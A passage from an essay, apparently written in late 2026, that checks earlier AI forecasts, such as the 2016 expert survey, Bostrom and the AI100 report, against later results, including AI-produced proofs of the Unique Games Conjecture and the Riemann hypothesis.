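| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Chatbots could do it by 2023 | Yes; slightly too late |
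| Write a school history essay that gets a high grade and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Chatbots could probably do it by 2023 | Mostly; too late |
| Beat the best Go players after practicing on no more games than they have played | 2034 | AlphaGo Zero used about 100 times as many | Not due yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Very probably feasible | Almost; decades too late |
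| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | 2059 | AI proved many, but people had posed the best-known problems | Partly; far too late for the proofs |

It is hard to say when machines met the translation standard. In 2019 Russell and Norvig's list of human-level achievements included Chinese-to-English translation only in a restricted domain. Chatbots could translate much more widely a few years later, but to show that they met the standard, someone would have had to compare them with bilingual amateurs on many kinds of text in many languages. So the 2024 forecast could be almost exactly right or a year or two late.

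The essay forecast is easier to judge. In September 2023, about two and a half years before the survey's forecast date, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots Competent at short essays. "Competent" only means as good as the median literate adult, whose essay may not earn a high grade. The survey also required the essay to get past a plagiarism detector, which in 2016 meant software that looked for copied passages. Chatbots rarely produce those. Schools later bought software meant to recognize AI writing, and the survey doesn't specify whether an essay has to get past that too.

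Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked all 32 tasks in February 2023 and judged that machines had publicly achieved 10 of them (90% confidence interval 7 to 15). The respondents had expected about 9. Progress had been faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19, or 0.21 in another version of Levermore's analysis (2023). Randomly swapping their forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks AI would manage first.

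That isn't much of an achievement, though. Someone who gave every task the same 31% chance, the share of tasks that had been achieved, would have scored about 0.215. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, and Levermore's method of rounding the forecasts made the researchers look a little worse than they were. But the score mostly tests forecasts for tasks they expected soon, and does little to test those for tasks such as mathematical research, where they later turned out to be wrong by decades.

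### Every task, but not every job

The 2016 survey also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The 50% date was 45 years away for tasks and 122 years away for occupations. This is strange, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too.

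In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in later surveys. They don't know what causes it but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have estimated when companies would replace workers, although the question was only about when machines would be able to do the jobs.

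The order of the questions may matter most. Respondents first gave dates for automating the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They then gave a date for all occupations. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate could easily push that date back. In 2016 the median estimates for automating AI researchers' jobs ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. Yet AI research is one of the tasks that machines were forecast to do better than people within 45 years.

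Even small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median answer was 40 years when people estimated how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines surpassing workers at every task, but 30% when they estimated the chance of this happening within 40 years.

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
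|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. A separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also put the date at 2060. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which probably explains much of the jump. The 2023 survey was also much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that the extra venues changed the results much.

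Over the same year, forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them became later, so researchers had changed their minds much less about individual tasks than about AI as a whole. The 13-year change is also smaller than the effect of the question's wording in 2023, when one version gave a 50% date 17 years away and the other gave one 34 years away. The survey dates are therefore weak evidence of when machines will surpass people at everything, though they are good evidence of how opinion changed.

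The earliest date in the table, 2025, has passed. In 2016 the respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would surpass workers at every task by then. This did not happen, but that hardly counts against the forecast, which implied a 90% chance that it wouldn't.

An older survey's forecasts will take decades to check. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts about an easier standard, a machine that can work in most professions as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median respondent gave such a machine an even chance of existing by 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later.

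### No superhuman robots on the horizon

AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) contrasts real AI with the AI in films, stating that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". This is the most quoted prediction from the first AI100 report, which seventeen researchers wrote in 2016.

If the sentence is about robots, it has held up well. Someone who took it as a forecast about AI in general would have been badly misled, because within ten years AI was proving theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove. But the prediction can't fail on its own terms, because "on the horizon" has no date and no event so far could show that a race of superhuman robots is possible.

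Elsewhere, the panel wrote that each application of AI "requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". This was a fair description of the field in 2016, but language models made it obsolete within a few years, since one model could write essays, translate and program. The panel was more accurate about robots, which it expected to remain restricted to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future because reliable mechanical devices are expensive and difficult to build. It also predicted that a typical North American city would have self-driving vehicles with on-time pickup and delivery by 2030, which is still a few years away.

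### The boxes marked "not yet achieved"

In 2023 Morris and colleagues listed no general AI systems at four levels of their table: Competent, Expert and Exceptional AGI, and artificial superintelligence. Their September 2025 revision still marked all four "not yet achieved". There is a strong case that the frontier models of late 2026 are Competent AGI and a weaker case that they are Expert AGI, but nobody can settle either question without an agreed list of tasks.

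Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, seems to have thought that no system had yet reached Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues say that this level is probably the closest match for Legg's definition of AGI, and his November 2026 forecast that "Minimal AGI" would probably arrive before 2028 implies that he didn't think it had arrived already. However, the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by Margondai and colleagues, says that frontier models "meet or exceed human capabilities" on doctoral-level science questions, competition mathematics and reasoning about images and text together. Those are several important tasks, but they aren't most cognitive tasks.

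There is little case for placing any model in the top two boxes. A model that proves a famous conjecture has reached the superhuman level at one kind of work, but a system in either box should also be able to do the open-ended tasks on which models did badly in METR's November tests.

Morris and colleagues also expected the most autonomous AI to come late. They described autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and thought full autonomy would probably require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. By late 2026, agents could work alone on software tasks that take a skilled person days. This contradicts the prediction only if the agents also meet the paper's requirements for full autonomy, which include acting as people would want without constant oversight and knowing when to ask for help.

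### Problems nobody had solved

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that AI was producing new theorems, some good enough for professional journals, but had made no great breakthrough. Within eight months, AI had settled several of the best-known problems in mathematics.

The first was the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made about it in 1946. People substantially improved on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

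On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results at once. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes the ones closest to his field in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They include faster ways to multiply large numbers and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

The conjecture concerns systems of equations such as

*x* − *y* = 1, *y* − *z* = 1, *z* − *x* = 1

where only the remainder after division by some number, say 5, matters. Adding the three left-hand sides gives 0 and adding the right-hand sides gives 3, so no choice of *x*, *y* and *z* satisfies all three equations. When a large system does have a perfect solution, a computer can find one easily by trying values for one variable and working out the others. The conjecture says that the problem becomes extremely hard if the best solution satisfies only 99% of the equations. Even finding values that satisfy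 1% is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For many practical optimization problems, it follows that improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard too.

The theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of representing information so that errors are easy to detect.

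Two more major results followed in November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a general form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The computer-checkable version of the proof has 17.4 million lines. Three days later, according to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different. The conjecture means that the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, has no efficient formula of a certain kind, although the very similar determinant does.

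These proofs avoid most of the problems with human baselines. Nobody has to recruit a sample of people, decide how long to give them or average their scores. Anyone was free to try the problems, often for decades, and nobody had solved them. A model can't have memorized an answer that didn't exist. A proof checker then tests whether the proof is correct, so the judges don't need to be better mathematicians than the machine. Aaronson notes that by late November several AI results had needed to be retracted, but none of those had a certificate in the proof language Lean.

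All of this depends on the problem having been open. A reader of Aaronson's post pointed to an announcement that a person might have proved the Riemann hypothesis several months earlier, in a proof about 2% as long as the AI's. If that proof is right, the AI proof is still an extraordinary feat, but it isn't an example of something no person had done.

Checkable proofs can also show which of two machines did better, even where no human has a score. Anthropic proved that the size of any formula for the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>), where *c* is a positive constant. OpenAI's bound has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3, so Anthropic's result is stronger. The best known formula has size about 2<sup>*n*</sup>, vastly larger than either bound, so there may still be much left to prove.

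An AI proving a result first doesn't show that people couldn't have proved it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumors of the AI proof. Another of the year's results was a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved it given some more years.

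Readers can't tell from published proofs how often the machines fail, either. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), Aaronson says he was surprised that OpenAI's October release didn't include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, because he assumed the company had tried it. A startup proved it weeks later with one of Anthropic's models. A mathematician who solves one famous problem in a lifetime is a great success, but a fair comparison of people and machines would also have to count the problems each attempted and the resources each used.

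A mathematician's work includes explaining proofs as well as finding them. Moshkovitz called OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She and other experts, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, spent weeks studying it with the help of GPT-6 Astra, and in November she gave a three-hour lecture on how the proof works. By the standards of a good journal, the paper's main idea was superhuman but its explanation was poor. A proof is even weaker evidence of an AI's ability to do work that a computer can't check, such as teaching a class or negotiating a contract.

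### Where people still lead

People's clearest advantage is in physical work. Margondai and colleagues compare robots' 12% success rate on household tasks, from the 2026 AI Index, with 100% for people. They assume the 100% because people routinely do these tasks. The gap is so large that measuring people's actual success rate would hardly change the conclusion.

People also learn from far less material than AI systems do. According to Margondai and colleagues, children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train language models on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The Go forecast in the 2016 survey also concerns how much practice a system needs. Grace and colleagues guessed that the champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo Zero, which is superhuman at playing Go but not at learning it from a human amount of practice, played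 4.9 million.

Two other often-quoted examples are too old to be good evidence of what people can still do better, because AI agents improved so much in 2026. In a 2024 study of a simulated software company, the best agents completed about 30% of 175 office tasks on their own. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, typically in a couple of minutes, while frontier systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. The best commercial systems were still far behind at the end of that year.

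### Who expected an uneven path?

Russell expected early AGI to be "very spiky", and Katja Grace expected machines to acquire different skills at different times. Both were broadly right. Morris and colleagues also expected uneven abilities, and suggested that developers publish a system's level on different tasks. They warned that the order in which a system gains abilities could matter for safety, since one that became expert in chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous.

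None of these accounts predicted which abilities would come first, so almost any uneven record of progress would have fit them. The researchers in the 2016 survey did predict an order, and much of it was wrong. They expected robots to fold laundry about four years before machines could write a good school essay. They expected machines to be able to do mathematical research in 2059, later than writing a best-selling book (2049) or doing a surgeon's work (2053). Seven years later, Grace and colleagues asked which jobs would be among the last that machines could take over. Computer and mathematical work was the most common kind of answer, with 91 responses.

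By late 2026 AI was furthest ahead in mathematics and programming, partly because developers can train it on problems whose answers a computer can check. Programmers and mathematicians also decide what is worth doing and explain it to other people, so their jobs may not be the first to disappear. But the respondents seem to have assumed that work that is hard for people would also be hard for machines.

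Bostrom compares AI progress to a train passing Humanville Station, and he puts a "few moments" between the village idiot and the best physicist. Both descriptions suggest that AI crosses human level at a single point. General-purpose models haven't followed that pattern so far, but his account could still describe the last part of the path if AI that does its own research quickly removes its remaining weaknesses.

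The surveys' single date for "every task" causes a similar misunderstanding. It estimates when machines will pass people at the last remaining task, so it is a poor guide to when they will do so at any particular kind of work. A mathematician who planned around 2047, for example, would have been about twenty years late.

### Claims that could fail

The table below sets some of the broader claims against what happened:

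| Claim | Source | Date | Outcome by late 2026 | Does this settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not within the twentieth century | Good | 1965 | Nobody built one | Yes; the date has passed |
| Even chance of machines that can do most professions by 2040–2050 | Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Not due yet | No |
| Only a few moments between the village idiot and the best physicist | Bostrom | 2015 | General models spent at least three years between the two | Counts against it, but neither level has a test |
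| No superhuman robots on the horizon | AI100 | 2016 | Robots far behind people at housework | No; it has no date |
| Early AGI will be "very spiky" | Russell | 2018 | AI far ahead at some tasks and behind at others | Supports it, but many other records would too |
| Competent AGI not yet achieved | Morris and colleagues | 2023 | Strong case that models had reached it | No; there is no agreed list of tasks |
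| Even chance by 2050 that AI can solve a long-standing mathematical problem | Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI solved several in 2026 | Yes; about 24 years too late |
| AI can do tasks that take people 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours | Cotra | January 2026 | About a working week | Mostly; her main estimate was too low |

Claims with dates and clear tests, such as Good's failed forecast, look worse than claims like "on the horizon", partly because such vague claims can't be proved wrong. Good and the survey respondents deserve some credit for making claims that others could check.

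Even a precise claim can leave room for argument. The 2023 survey asked when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, "without more input from humans". Alpöge got Anthropic's models to produce the proof, and the survey doesn't explain how much guidance would count as input. Someone could therefore defend the 2050 date by insisting on none, or argue that experts always underestimate AI by ignoring the condition. The Unique Games Conjecture and the other results from 2026 make the strict reading much harder to defend, but setting a limit in advance could have avoided the dispute.

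Hindsight also affects which predictions people remember. After the news about the Riemann hypothesis, an anonymous reader of Aaronson's blog announced winning a one-penny bet that someone would resolve it by the end of 2027. Unlike most of the famous predictions, the bet had both a date and a clear test. But people who lose such bets have less reason to post about them.
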